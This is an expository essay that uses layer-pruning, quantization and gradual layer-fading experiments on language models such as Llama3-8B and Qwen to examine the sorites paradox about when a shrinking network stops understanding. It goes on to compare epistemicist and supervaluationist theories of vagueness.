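Models often keep answering multiple-choice questions correctly as many layers are deleted, then fail abruptly. Shi and colleagues investigated why in Llama3-8B and Llama2-7B (32 layers each) and Qwen3-4B (36 layers).

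They removed layers greedily. At each stage they ran 256 science questions through the network, measured how much each remaining layer changed the residual stream, and deleted the layer that changed it least. They scored each layer as one minus the cosine of the angle between the stream before and after it. If a layer turns (2, 0, 1) into (2, 1, 1), the cosine is $5/\sqrt{30}$, or about 0.91, so the layer scores 0.09. They rescored the remaining layers after each deletion because it changes the input to other layers.

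When a deletion hurt accuracy too much, they went back to the full network and chose a new set of layers to remove, so their series differs slightly from the one in the heap argument, which removes one layer at a time. Their 25-layer version of Llama3-8B lacks layers 18 to 24, while their 24-layer version lacks layers 21 to 28. Going from the first to the second restores three layers and removes four others. Evidence that a network tolerates losing a single layer therefore doesn't support the premise "if the 25-layer network understands, so does the 24-layer one". From 24 layers down to 16, each network is the previous one minus a single layer.

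To follow how an answer forms, the researchers read off the network's preference after every layer. They applied the output table to the residual stream partway through, as if the remaining layers had nothing to add. This technique is called the logit lens, after "logit", the name for a raw score before the network converts it into a probability. For each question they took the score of the correct option minus the score of the best wrong option. The average over all $N$ questions is the decision margin at layer $l$:

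$$M_l = \frac{(r_1 - w_1) + (r_2 - w_2) + \dots + (r_N - w_N)}{N}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of the correct option on question $i$ after layer $l$, and $w_i$ is the highest score among the wrong options. If the correct option scores 2.1 and the best wrong one 1.6, the question contributes 0.5. The paper's text describes the margin as a gap in probability, but its formula uses raw scores. A positive average doesn't guarantee that most answers are correct. If one question has a margin of +5 and four have margins of −1, the average is +0.2, but only one answer in five is correct.

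In the full networks, the margin is negative through the early layers and turns positive rather suddenly, at layer 18 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 in Llama2-7B and layer 30 in Qwen3-4B. Shi and colleagues call the layers before this point the Silent Phase and those after it the Decisive Phase. For the first 13 or so layers of Llama3-8B, the same option scores highest on almost every question. The choices spread out over the next few layers before the correct option scores highest.

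Deleting layers only from the Decisive Phase reduces the margin but leaves it positive at the last layer. When the deletions extend far enough into the Silent Phase, the margin stays negative through the last layer, and the network favours the same option every time, as its early layers did.

Models whose margin turned positive at a later layer tended to collapse after losing a smaller share of their layers, with a correlation of −0.96 across models and tests. This fits the researchers' account, since Qwen3-4B has only a sixth of its depth left after this transition. But the data come from three models, two of which have their transitions one layer apart. The points nearly form two clusters, and a line through two clusters will usually fit well, so showing that the rule is general would take many more models.

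Shi and colleagues compared the full Llama3-8B with a version that had lost half its layers and could no longer answer questions. When they averaged over all the tokens in a question, the last layer of the halved network most resembled layer 24 of the original, but at the token where the answer was due, it most resembled layer 9. They conclude that the halved network kept its high-level information about the question but could not turn it into a decision.

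That conclusion would matter to anyone who identifies understanding with internal organisation, because the organisation might remain after the network stops answering correctly. But similar states are weak evidence of that organisation. Gahtan and colleagues used the same measure to compare layers within a network, and found them about as similar in networks with random weights as in trained ones. Much of the similarity between layers comes from the way a residual stream accumulates its contents. Shi and colleagues also found that Llama2-7B kept highly similar states on HellaSwag while scoring no better than chance.

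They also gave some of the pruned networks recovery training, after which the difference between networks one deleted layer apart was sharpest. After training, Llama3-8B averaged 83.8% on the seven tests with four layers removed, 83.5% with seven removed and 84.6% with ten removed. With 12 of the 32 layers removed (37.5%), training could partially restore the transition to a positive margin. With 13 (40.6%) or 14 removed, training improved the margin but never brought it above zero. The 12-layer cut removes layers 17 to 28, and the thirteenth deletion is layer 10.

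This result comes from one model and one training recipe of three passes through the data, so it doesn't settle whether layer 10 is a boundary of any kind. A longer or better recipe might restore the performance of the 19-layer network too.

MKA, a merging method in the same comparison, averaged between 56% and 60% at the three milder cuts, well below greedy deletion. It scored about 50% on two of the tests, which is chance level because each question has two options. An established deletion method did just as badly on those tests, so these results provide little evidence about merging in general.

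### Arithmetic can fail before summaries do

In a multiple-choice test, the network only has to pick one of a few given answers. Shrestha and colleagues also used tasks in which the network has to write the answer itself. They first deleted one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B. Some of these deletions severely lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks. Scores on XSUM, a news summarization test, mostly held steady. The positions of the critical layers varied between models.

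One pruned model set up a word problem correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. Asked how many eggs a flock lays in a week, it found that there were 4 × 8 = 32 chickens, then multiplied 32 by 6 eggs a day and got 364 instead of 192. It then multiplied 364 by 7 and got that wrong too.

Errors like these might occur because one wrong token in a long answer leads to others. To rule this out, the researchers used 200 problems such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", all with single-digit answers, and checked only whether the network gave the correct digit the highest probability as the next token. Deleting a single layer near the middle of Llama still reduced accuracy substantially. When they removed about a quarter of the layers, average accuracy across three model families fell from 72.5% to 29%, and recovery training raised it to 51.1%.

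The results were similar for brackets. Qwen correctly supplied the one missing closing bracket in 85% of 200 Python expressions before pruning, 40% after losing seven layers, and 49.5% after recovery training.

Qwen made far more errors of both logic and arithmetic on GSM8K after it was pruned and retrained. The original got about 11% of the problems wrong, and the pruned model about 71%. The researchers took 100 wrong answers from each and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sort the mistakes. Errors of logic alone made up 67 of the original's 100 and 66 of the pruned model's, while purely arithmetical errors rose from 14 to 23. Those counts could suggest that pruning spares reasoning and damages calculation, but they don't reflect how many more problems the pruned model got wrong. As a share of all problems, errors of logic alone rose from about 7% to 47%, and purely arithmetical errors from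 about 1.5% to 16%.

Removing layers can also damage a model's ability to summarise. Llama and Mistral each lost the quarter of their layers that made the least change, then had recovery training on the same kind of data. Llama kept 75.4% of its summarising score, but Mistral kept only 6.6%. Mistral did better on mathematics, where it kept 39.5%. Abilities do not disappear in a fixed order, so the answer to when a shrinking network stops understanding depends on the task and the model.

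### What recovery training brings back

For most of the recovery training, Shrestha and colleagues trained the pruned network on the original network's answers to a large set of prompts. The Llama model, with eight layers deleted by least change, recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, which the researchers call classification, and 63.4% on tasks that required it to write.

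Part of this gap comes from the scoring. Random guessing gets half the questions right on a two-option test but almost none on GSM8K. On the seven multiple-choice tests, a network that only guessed would score about half as well as the original Llama model. Subtracting the score expected from guessing lowers the pruned model's 90% to about 84%. That is still clearly above 63.4%, but the raw figure makes multiple-choice ability look more durable than it is.

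The researchers then made things easier by training on the very task they were going to test. They collected eight answers from each original network to every GSM8K training problem and adjusted all the weights of its pruned counterpart to match. These are the best scores each pruned network reached:

| Model | Layers deleted | Original GSM8K score | After deletion | After task-specific training |
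|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 46.1% | Not stated | 11.3% |

Mistral may have done worse because it was trained on the original model's answers, only 42.6% of which were correct. That explanation doesn't work for Llama and Qwen, whose training answers were 86.0% and 94.3% correct.

These scores evidently depend heavily on the training method, and not every method has been tried, so the remaining layers may be capable of more. Llama reached 60.1% on GSM8K after the general recovery training, higher than after training on GSM8K itself. A version of Mistral with seven layers removed reached 28.5% with the help of reinforcement learning.

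More training doesn't restore all the lost abilities, either. Training the pruned Qwen on ten times as much data raised its mathematics score from 32.9% to 53.6% of the original and improved its score on one of the two programming tests. But it got worse at the other programming test and at summarising, so the average over the four tasks rose only from 46.8% to 48.0%.

The largest effort Shrestha and colleagues examined was Minitron, a public model made from Llama 3.1 8B by cutting half the layers and then training the result on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. After they trained it further, it reached 49.2% of the original's GSM8K score. Minitron's makers report better results after several more rounds of training on selected material, which the public version had not received.

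Recovery training complicates the heap argument. It changes much or all of the remaining network, so a retrained 20-layer network differs from a retrained 19-layer one by far more than one layer. It also obscures what the pruned network could do before retraining. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5% after about 54,000 examples. The training may have reconnected an ability that deletion had only interrupted, or taught a new one, and we can't tell which from the scores. Anyone testing a series should therefore report results for each network before and after training.

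### How much the later layers build on one another

In 2024 Andrey Gromov and colleagues reported that removing half of a language model's layers had little effect on its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The finding raised the question of what the later layers were doing, although Csordás and colleagues note that it did not extend to mathematics.

Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, usually on ten GSM8K problems, and measured how much every later layer's contribution changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed the later contributions a good deal, while skipping one in the second half changed them very little. The second-half layers still mattered about as much as the early ones for predicting the next token. Each of them seems to adjust the answer without relying much on the adjustments made just before it. Skipping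 a later layer only at earlier positions in the text barely affected what the network predicted afterwards.

This helps explain why deleting a layer in the second half of the network often does little harm. The network loses one adjustment, but the rest still work. Layers in the first half depend more on one another, so deleting one disturbs everything that follows.

They also trained linear maps to predict the states of a deeper Qwen model from those of a shallower one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. For example, a layer a third of the way through the shallower model corresponded roughly to one a third of the way through the deeper model. The deeper model seems to spread the same work over more and smaller steps.

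In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula to about 200 training runs and found that the part of a model's prediction error due to limited depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. They attribute this to many middle layers that perform similar functions and average out each other's errors. Under the formula, going from 32 layers to 31 raises this part of the error by about 3%. Going from two layers to one would double it, if the formula holds for networks that shallow.

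The formula describes networks that were each trained from scratch at their own depth. Average error should rise smoothly across a series of such networks as depth decreases, whereas pruning layers from a finished network can make its performance collapse. But a smooth average can hide the rapid loss of particular abilities, so it doesn't show that the separately trained networks would lose arithmetic gradually.

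Several groups have tried to measure a network's "effective depth", meaning roughly how many of its layers contribute substantially to its output. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, studied Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They found that the effective share of the layers stayed about the same as models grew. It also did not rise for models trained to reason at length or for harder problems.

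However, the share depends heavily on the measure. For the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, Hu and colleagues found that the substantial work ended at layer 46, 57 or 59, depending on which of their three measures they used. For one small model, a single measure put that endpoint at layer 1 on school mathematics and layer 24 on competition problems. They acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. Using one of the same measures, *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) found that most models settle on a prediction about tables only after 75–90% of their layers.

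Some evidence suggests that difficulty does matter. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories and asked how two people were related. They set the difficulty by the number of links in the chain of relations, from two to ten. In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer to an easy story became readable several layers before the answer to a hard one. The effect was clearer in models trained on the task. If the effect is general, a shrinking network would lose long chains of reasoning before short ones, even within one kind of question.

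*From Words to Amino Acids* found that most of the protein models it examined have weak later layers, as text models do. In ESM3, however, the layers whose removal mattered least were mainly at the beginning.

In *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) found that for over 75% of the questions a model already answered correctly, a shorter chain of its own layers also gave the right answer. They searched for a separate chain for each question, so the result doesn't show that a single smaller network could do the original's work. The search used the known answer to tell when it had succeeded, and if a question has four options, trying enough chains will often produce the right letter by luck. When the search could repeat layers as well as skip them, all six models they tested reached exactly 95.8% on a set of easy science questions, including one that had started at 24.8%, about what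 guessing would give.

Gahtan and colleagues measure how varied the states of the residual stream are. By this measure, models with 7 billion parameters or more have an effective depth of only 3–5% of their layers, while pruning studies report that 25–50% of layers can be removed. None of these figures is the number of layers a network needs in order to understand.

### Compression that keeps every layer

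Rounding a network's weights leaves its depth unchanged, and it can remove far more information than deleting layers can before scores fall noticeably. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared 32-bit and 4-bit versions of several models. Llama 3.1 8B went from 82.6% to 81.4% on GSM8K, although each weight took up one-eighth as much storage. The largest drop for any model on any test was 3.1 percentage points. Deleting eight layers removes only about a fifth of the weights but left a nearly identical model at 0.9%, so the amount removed is a poor guide to how much ability is lost.

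Even so, a 4-bit network is not an exact substitute for the original. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* warns against treating stable accuracy as proof that nothing has gone wrong. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) reports that quantization harms performance more on reasoning tasks than on general ones, and more in small models than in large ones. It found that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did much worse on competition mathematics at 4 bits. Quantization therefore approximately preserves behaviour for some models and tasks but not for others.

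At lower precision the losses become obvious, and models typically write more. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that models with 3-bit weights were less accurate and wrote longer chains of reasoning, 32% longer in one case. The models that lost the most accuracy also tended to write the most. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models with 2-bit weights get stuck repeating themselves and reach the length limit before finishing. The effect was mild in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and strong in one with 8 billion.

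The bit counts used to label compressed models can be misleading, so a series arranged by label may not have the steps it appears to have. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) tested three versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 mathematics problems. The 16-bit version solved 27, the 4-bit version 26 and the "2-bit" version 20. But the "2-bit" version stores extra tables for decoding its weights, and with these included it uses an effective 7.23 bits per weight.

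Recovery training also helps low-precision models. *Right On Q* (2026) trained such models on text they had generated themselves. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with 2-bit weights scored 46.6% on a programming test, compared with 28.3% under an earlier training method. Much of a smaller model's improvement in mathematics came from no longer repeating the same sentence or calculation.

Rounding also allows much finer steps than deleting layers does. An engineer could round the weights of Llama 3 8B one at a time, producing a series of about 8 billion networks in which no practical test could tell most neighbours apart. The fully rounded network might still do a good deal. To reach one that clearly understands nothing, the engineer would then have to set the rounded weights to zero, again one at a time.

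## Whether a sudden collapse marks the end of understanding

Pruning experiments seem to offer a simple answer to the heap argument. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted blocks of layers from several language models and tested what remained on the MMLU exam. Accuracy stayed nearly level at first, then dropped sharply to about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The drop came after they removed 45–55% of the layers from Llama-2 models, 35% from Mistral 7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from Qwen models. They concluded that a model loses essential knowledge at a critical threshold, which differs between models.

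If a 17-layer network scores 60% and the 16-layer network scores 25%, it seems false that the second understands if the first does. An engineer appears to have found the point where understanding ends by measuring it, which would leave philosophers nothing to solve.

This is a good reply to the argument about that particular row of networks, but it is much less clear that the reply shows where understanding ends.

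### Fading a layer out

Tolerance concerns small steps, and a whole layer is a large one. Someone who thinks one heartbeat can't turn a child into an adolescent may still think a year can. Similarly, a collapse between two neighbouring networks may show only that the step between them was too large.

It is easy to build a finer series. Instead of deleting a layer, the engineer multiplies its contribution to the residual stream by a factor $\alpha$:

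$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \alpha\,(a_l + m_l)$$

The layer works normally when $\alpha$ is 1 and contributes nothing when $\alpha$ is 0. If an engineer lowers $\alpha$ from 1 to 0 in a thousand steps for each of the 32 layers in turn, she reaches the model with no layers after 32,000 steps.

Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026), in *TAPIOCA*, gradually removed a single layer of a Llama 3.1 8B model with extra training in mathematics. As they lowered $\alpha$ from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2, the model's accuracy on MMLU questions was 36.7%, 37.4%, 37.0%, 37.8%, 37.8% and 38.9%. Accuracy rose because they had picked a layer whose removal helps on this test. The scores are consistent with a test of 270 questions, the size of MMLU's high-school mathematics section, which would put them between 99 and 105 correct answers. A difference that small may be luck, but accuracy did not collapse when the layer was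 completely removed.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect small changes. A model like Llama 3 8B computes its output with additions, multiplications and other continuous functions, so its output probabilities change continuously with $\alpha$. For any finite list of prompts and any limit, however small, the engineer can choose steps so fine that no next-token probability moves by more than that limit in one step. This assumes exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers, which sets a smallest possible step. Some other models also send each token to a few of many "expert" components, so a tiny change can switch experts abruptly.

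The chosen answer can still change abruptly. Suppose that at one step the model gives "yes" a probability of 50.1% and "no" 49.9% in reply to "Is Paris in France?", and at the next step the two figures are reversed. If the program always picks the likelier token, the answer goes from right to wrong, although each probability moved by only 0.2 percentage points. If the program instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities, the model's behaviour hardly changes, and it would answer correctly about 499 times in 1,000 instead of 501.

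*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports this pattern in models that judged statements true or false while researchers disrupted part of their computation at increasing strengths. A negative margin means the verdict "false". On false statements, Qwen's margin went from −11.9 to −7.2 at the first level of disruption and +0.4 at the second, and its verdict stayed correct until the margin passed zero. Accuracy on a whole test can also decline gradually. In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026), reducing one part of a Llama model's weights to 75% and then 50% of their normal size lowered its score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 57.8% to 53.9% and then 46.8%.

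A probability that changes continuously can still fall steeply, and most of the drop might occur while $\alpha$ goes from 0.51 to 0.49. But the engineer can divide that interval into another thousand steps, and it is again hard to believe that any one of them ended the model's understanding. The collapse therefore defeats the heap argument about whole layers but not the one about faded layers.

### All-or-nothing scoring

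A test's scoring rule can also make a gradual decline look like a sudden collapse. Suppose the correct answer is 20 tokens long and the test gives credit only if every token is right. If each token independently has probability $p$ of being right, the chance of a perfect answer is $p^{20}$.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all 20 are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
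| 0.98 | 67% | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |

A network that drops from the first row to the last almost never passes the test, but it still gets four out of five tokens right.

Multiple-choice tests don't require long answers, but they have a cutoff. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score $z$ changes smoothly but a success is recorded only if $z$ is above some threshold. For a multiple-choice question, $z$ can be the correct option's lead over the highest-scoring wrong option, and the threshold is zero.

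The whole test then collapses more suddenly when the questions have similar leads. If the leads on 100 questions all lie between 0.4 and 0.6, lowering every lead by 0.7 makes all 100 answers wrong. If the leads are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the same change makes only about seven answers wrong. This probably explains some of the sharpness in the pruning results of Shi and colleagues, since in two of their three models the average lead at the last layer fell steadily before it turned negative.

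### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers first argued about this effect in growing networks. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and many such abilities seemed to appear suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps might come from how the answers were scored. When GPT-3 models added four-digit numbers, accuracy seemed to jump with size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance.

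They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for models on these tests appeared under two scores, one for matching the answer exactly and one for ranking the right option first. The researchers also produced a jump on purpose, using a family of networks that compress and rebuild images. The networks improved smoothly with size, but seemed to gain the ability to rebuild images suddenly when the researchers counted only images with an error below a cutoff. They did not claim that language models can't have emergent abilities.

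One reply concerns their measure of sharpness, which divides the total improvement by the median improvement from one model to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total improvement is 85 points and the median is 10, so the sharpness is 8.5. That is below the threshold for emergence, even though the jump from 20% to 90% is obvious.

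Other replies use continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored MMLU by the probability of the right option instead of accuracy and still found a tipping point during training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random starting weights and found that the models fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure of each answer's worst token.

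The newest evidence identifies a change in attention patterns as a cause of sudden improvement. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied small language models saved at intervals during training. In one task, a sequence began to repeat and the model had to supply the next item. The probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. The researchers then made 16 attention heads in the earlier version use the attention patterns of the later one, which recovered most of the improvement, a result that a scoring cutoff can't explain. However, later in training the saved versions were 1,000 steps apart, so the jump may be a steep slope when plotted step by step.

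In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how AI models work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that scoring explains some sudden changes but not all. They add that a network can change sharply when many heads each change gradually, so a real jump in ability doesn't require a jump in any one component.

These studies concern networks that grow or learn, and the evidence about shrinking ones is mixed. After Gromov and colleagues gave their pruned models recovery training on web text, next-token prediction declined slowly and steadily through the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed, as Schaeffer's group would expect. Before that training, though, next-token prediction also collapsed at about the same point. In the single-digit arithmetic test of Shrestha and colleagues, the probability of the right digit fell substantially along with the accuracy, and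 neither long answers nor a cutoff can explain that drop.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the dispute is partly about how a metric relates to mastery of a task. If a model has to copy a 20-digit account number, one wrong digit spoils the payment, so all-or-nothing scoring is appropriate and the collapse is a real loss of usefulness. But a clerk who often mistypes a digit can still understand what an account number is.

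### More than one cliff

Even a genuine collapse is a collapse of some particular ability. Gromov and colleagues found that any amount of pruning harmed performance on GSM8K and HellaSwag, although MMLU scores held up much longer. The results of Shi and colleagues show the same unevenness in a single step:

| Test | Llama3-8B without layer 19 | Without layers 17 and 18 |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a scene) | 71.9% | 37.6% |
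| MMLU (exam questions) | 64.7% | 41.4% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 79.9% | 77.1% |

Deleting layers can improve one ability while damaging another. When Sharma and colleagues removed several layers from their mathematics model, its MMLU score rose from 36.7% to 44.1%. But removing any layer lowered its score on MATH500, which tests the kind of mathematics the model had been trained on.

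We therefore have to decide how the abilities combine before we can draw a single line for "understands simple English sentences". If understanding requires all of them, it ends at the first collapse. If any one is enough, it ends at the last. If it requires most of them, it ends somewhere in between. The test results don't determine which rule to use. Testing more abilities makes the problem worse. If a thousand abilities each collapse at a different point, the number remaining shrinks a little at a time, and the heap argument applies again with abilities in place of grains.

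### Blocked or gone

A person with laryngitis can't speak English for a few days but hasn't forgotten it. Linguists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, which is knowledge of a language, from performance, which is its use on a given occasion. Similarly, a pruned network might fail a test while keeping most of what it needs to pass.

A collapse can occur partly because the layer after a gap receives unfamiliar input. *Ghosted Layers* (2026) attributes a loss of performance to this mismatch and puts a single substitute layer in the gap to correct it. If such a small correction restored an ability, the surviving layers presumably contained most of it already. Similarly, the mathematics model that improved when it lost layers received no training between the two tests, so its remaining layers could evidently do more than its original score suggested. Some of the gain may be luck,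 however, because the researchers chose which layers to delete by their effect on test scores.

Marking can also mistake a change in the form of a model's output for lost competence. When Shrestha and colleagues deleted layer 24 from Mistral 7B, the model gave valid answers and then rambled. Its scores did not drop, but a marker who rejected any extra text would have recorded a collapse. The study's single-digit questions avoided this problem, and arithmetic still got worse. That is better evidence of lost competence, though it isn't conclusive, because the network might still compute the right digit but fail to pass it to the output.

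Recovery training can't easily settle the matter, because it may either restore access to an ability or teach it again. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Snell and colleagues that extra training can unlock abilities that smaller models have but can't use. Barez and colleagues likewise warn that training a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge may suppress the behaviour and leave the knowledge in place. But a network with random weights, which nobody thinks understands any mathematics, would also learn some from enough examples.

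An experimenter could compare how quickly a pruned network and a randomly initialized network of the same shape learn. If the pruned network recovered after a few hundred examples and the random one needed millions, much of the ability had probably survived the pruning. But the pruned network's general knowledge of language would also help it learn faster. A stricter experiment would retrain the pruned network on text that contains no arithmetic and check whether its ability to do arithmetic returned.

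Failure to recover is inconclusive too, and Shrestha and colleagues explicitly decline to infer from it that recovery is impossible.

If "understand" means performing reliably, a blocked ability is lost until somebody repairs it. Someone who takes it to mean having the right internal organisation can say that the network still understands, but must then say how much repair is allowed. Inserting one substitute layer looks like unblocking and training on 94 billion tokens looks like teaching, but there is no obvious place to draw the line in another long series of cases between them.

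### Too few layers to finish a computation

Some collapses have an internal cause that would justify drawing a line. The best-understood example is the loss of the ability to continue a repeated sequence, such as adding C after "A B C A B". A transformer usually does this in two steps. First, a head in one layer records the previous token at each position, so the position of C is marked "after B". Then, at the final B, a head in a later layer attends to the position with that mark and copies its token, C. The second head needs the first head's output, so the two can't be in the same layer.

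In a 2022 experiment described by Barez and colleagues, Catherine Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the attention calculation to include information about the previous token from the start. One-layer models then developed an ability to learn from earlier text that they otherwise never acquired. We therefore know why two layers, but not one, are enough for this method of continuing a sequence.

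Even here, fading out the first head would not produce a break. Suppose the second head gives the right position a relevance score of 8 and 99 other positions a score of 0. Attention turns these into proportions, and the right position gets

$$\frac{e^{8\alpha}}{e^{8\alpha} + 99}$$

of the head's attention if its score shrinks in proportion to $\alpha$. That is 97% at full strength, 80% when $\alpha$ is 0.75, 36% at 0.5, 7% at 0.25 and 1% at 0. Most of the fall happens in the middle, whatever test anyone uses. It would be reasonable to say that the mechanism works at 0.9 and not at 0.1, but hard to defend a line between 0.47 and 0.46.

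Shi and colleagues similarly claim that larger models with too many layers deleted lack the depth to reach a decision. Their evidence comes from adding random noise to the residual stream. Slight noise greatly reduced the correct option's lead when added in the layers before that option moves ahead, while the later layers tolerated much more. The two groups therefore seem to work differently, but the researchers don't identify a computation that the deleted layers would have completed.

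According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a claim that an ability has emerged is stronger if it holds across different metrics, test materials and prompts, and if a check of the mechanism supports it. The same standard suits claims that an ability has ended. If a collapse meets this standard, an engineer has a good reason to draw the line there for that ability. For example, "if the two-layer network can continue a repeated sequence this way, so can the one-layer network" is false, and we can explain why. But understanding simple English sentences presumably depends on many mechanisms, which may not all fail at the same layer.

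## Where the line falls according to theories of vagueness

If we know the mechanism behind a narrow ability, we can justify drawing a line for it, but many abilities fade gradually. Philosophers disagree about where the line falls in those cases, and we can compare their theories by applying each to the same series of networks.

Suppose the engineer who fades out layers in 32,000 small steps starts with a model that is good at arithmetic. This gives her 32,001 networks, from network 0 (the full model) to network 32,000 (no working layers). Let "understands arithmetic" mean reliably solving new arithmetic problems. A laboratory tests every network on the same huge set of new problems, and the scores fall from 98% to almost nothing, never by a noticeable amount in one step. Everyone agrees that the first few thousand networks understand arithmetic and that the last few thousand don't. Network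 12,000 solves about half the problems, and people who have seen all the results still disagree about whether it understands arithmetic.

The heap argument for this series has 32,000 conditionals, beginning with "if network 0 understands arithmetic, so does network 1".

### An exact line that nobody can find

Epistemicists hold that exactly one of these conditionals is false. Williamson, the best-known modern epistemicist, argues that removing one particular grain ends a heap, although nobody can find out which grain it is. On this view, some network is the last that understands arithmetic. If it is network 11,482, then "if network 11,482 understands arithmetic, so does network 11,483" is false, and the other 31,999 conditionals are true. Network 12,000 then doesn't understand arithmetic, but nobody could know that, and the most anyone may assert is that it either understands arithmetic or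 doesn't.

Epistemicism leaves ordinary logic intact and explains why the conditionals are tempting. If the line is equally likely to fall at any of 10,000 steps, each conditional in that stretch has a 99.99% chance of being true. But one of them must be false, because the series starts with a network that understands and ends with one that doesn't. According to the epistemicist diagnosis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness, we mistakenly round each conditional's tiny chance of being false down to zero.

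Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, says epistemicists have to make it credible that exact lines exist and explain why nobody can find them.

Williamson explains our ignorance of where the line falls by a margin for error. If network 11,482 is the last one that understands arithmetic, a judge who says it does is right only by luck, since she would have said the same of network 11,483. She can know that a network understands only if the next one does too, so she can't know that network 11,482 does. Exact scores don't help her, because the line depends on how a great many people use the word "understands", and Williamson thinks its position is as hard to predict as the weather far ahead. The margin for error doesn't restart the heap argument, because if someone knows that a network understands, it follows that the next one understands, but not that anyone knows it does.

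Critics have questioned both Williamson's explanation of our ignorance about borderline cases and his claim that we are ignorant. Ray (2004), in *Williamson's master argument on vagueness*, argues that the margin for error does not explain this ignorance and that Williamson's argument relies on an assumption he never justifies. Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, examines Williamson's earlier reasoning that a borderline statement is true or false, that we know neither that it is true nor that it is false, and that we are therefore ignorant of something. Dorr points out that Williamson considers denying the first premise but never the second.

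The exact line itself is harder to make credible. People use "understands" loosely, and it is hard to see how their usage could separate two networks that none of them would ever treat differently. Williamson replies that usage fixes meaning in a way nobody can calculate, and that rival theorists can't calculate it either. He adds that where usage is evenly balanced the statement is false, because falsity is just the absence of truth. This rule may apply too widely. If people are equally divided over whether network 12,000 "understands" arithmetic and over whether it is "innumerate", the rule makes both statements false, although we meant "innumerate" to cover every network that doesn't understand arithmetic.

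The University of Leeds' *A puzzle about fuzzy boundaries* uses procrastination to illustrate a further difficulty with psychological words. If someone is procrastinating, a psychologist in ideal conditions could plausibly know it. The same seems true of understanding arithmetic, at least if that means reliable performance. But suppose nobody can know the answer in a borderline case such as network 12,000. Then nobody could know that the network understands arithmetic, so it doesn't. We have now worked out the answer, which contradicts the supposition that nobody can know it. To avoid the contradiction, an epistemicist has to say that some networks understand arithmetic although no possible test could establish it.

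### Some step matters, but no step in particular

If there is no line, nobody can be ignorant of where it falls. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, illustrates this with an invented word. A number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. Nobody is ignorant of whether 14 is nice, because the rule doesn't cover it. The word's meaning is incomplete, and we could complete it in more than one way.

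Fine proposes that a vague statement is true if it comes out true on every permissible way of making it precise, and false if it comes out false on every one. Otherwise it is neither. This theory is called supervaluationism. Suppose, to keep the example small, that the meaning of "understands arithmetic" permits only three lines, after network 10,000, 12,000 or 14,000:

| Statement | Line after 10,000 | Line after 12,000 | Line after 14,000 | Result |
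|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 9,000 understands | True | True | True | True |
| Network 13,000 understands | False | False | True | Neither |
| Network 13,000 understands or it doesn't | True | True | True | True |
| Network 12,000 understands and 12,001 doesn't | False | True | False | Neither |
| Some network understands and the next one doesn't | True | True | True | True |

The general premise, that whenever a network understands so does the next one, is false because on every permissible line some network understands and the next one doesn't. No single conditional from one network to the next is false, but three are neither true nor false, and with a realistic range of lines thousands would be. We may not assert that network 13,000 understands or that it doesn't, but we may assert that if it does, so does network 11,000, because no permissible line counts only the weaker network, 13,000,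 as understanding.

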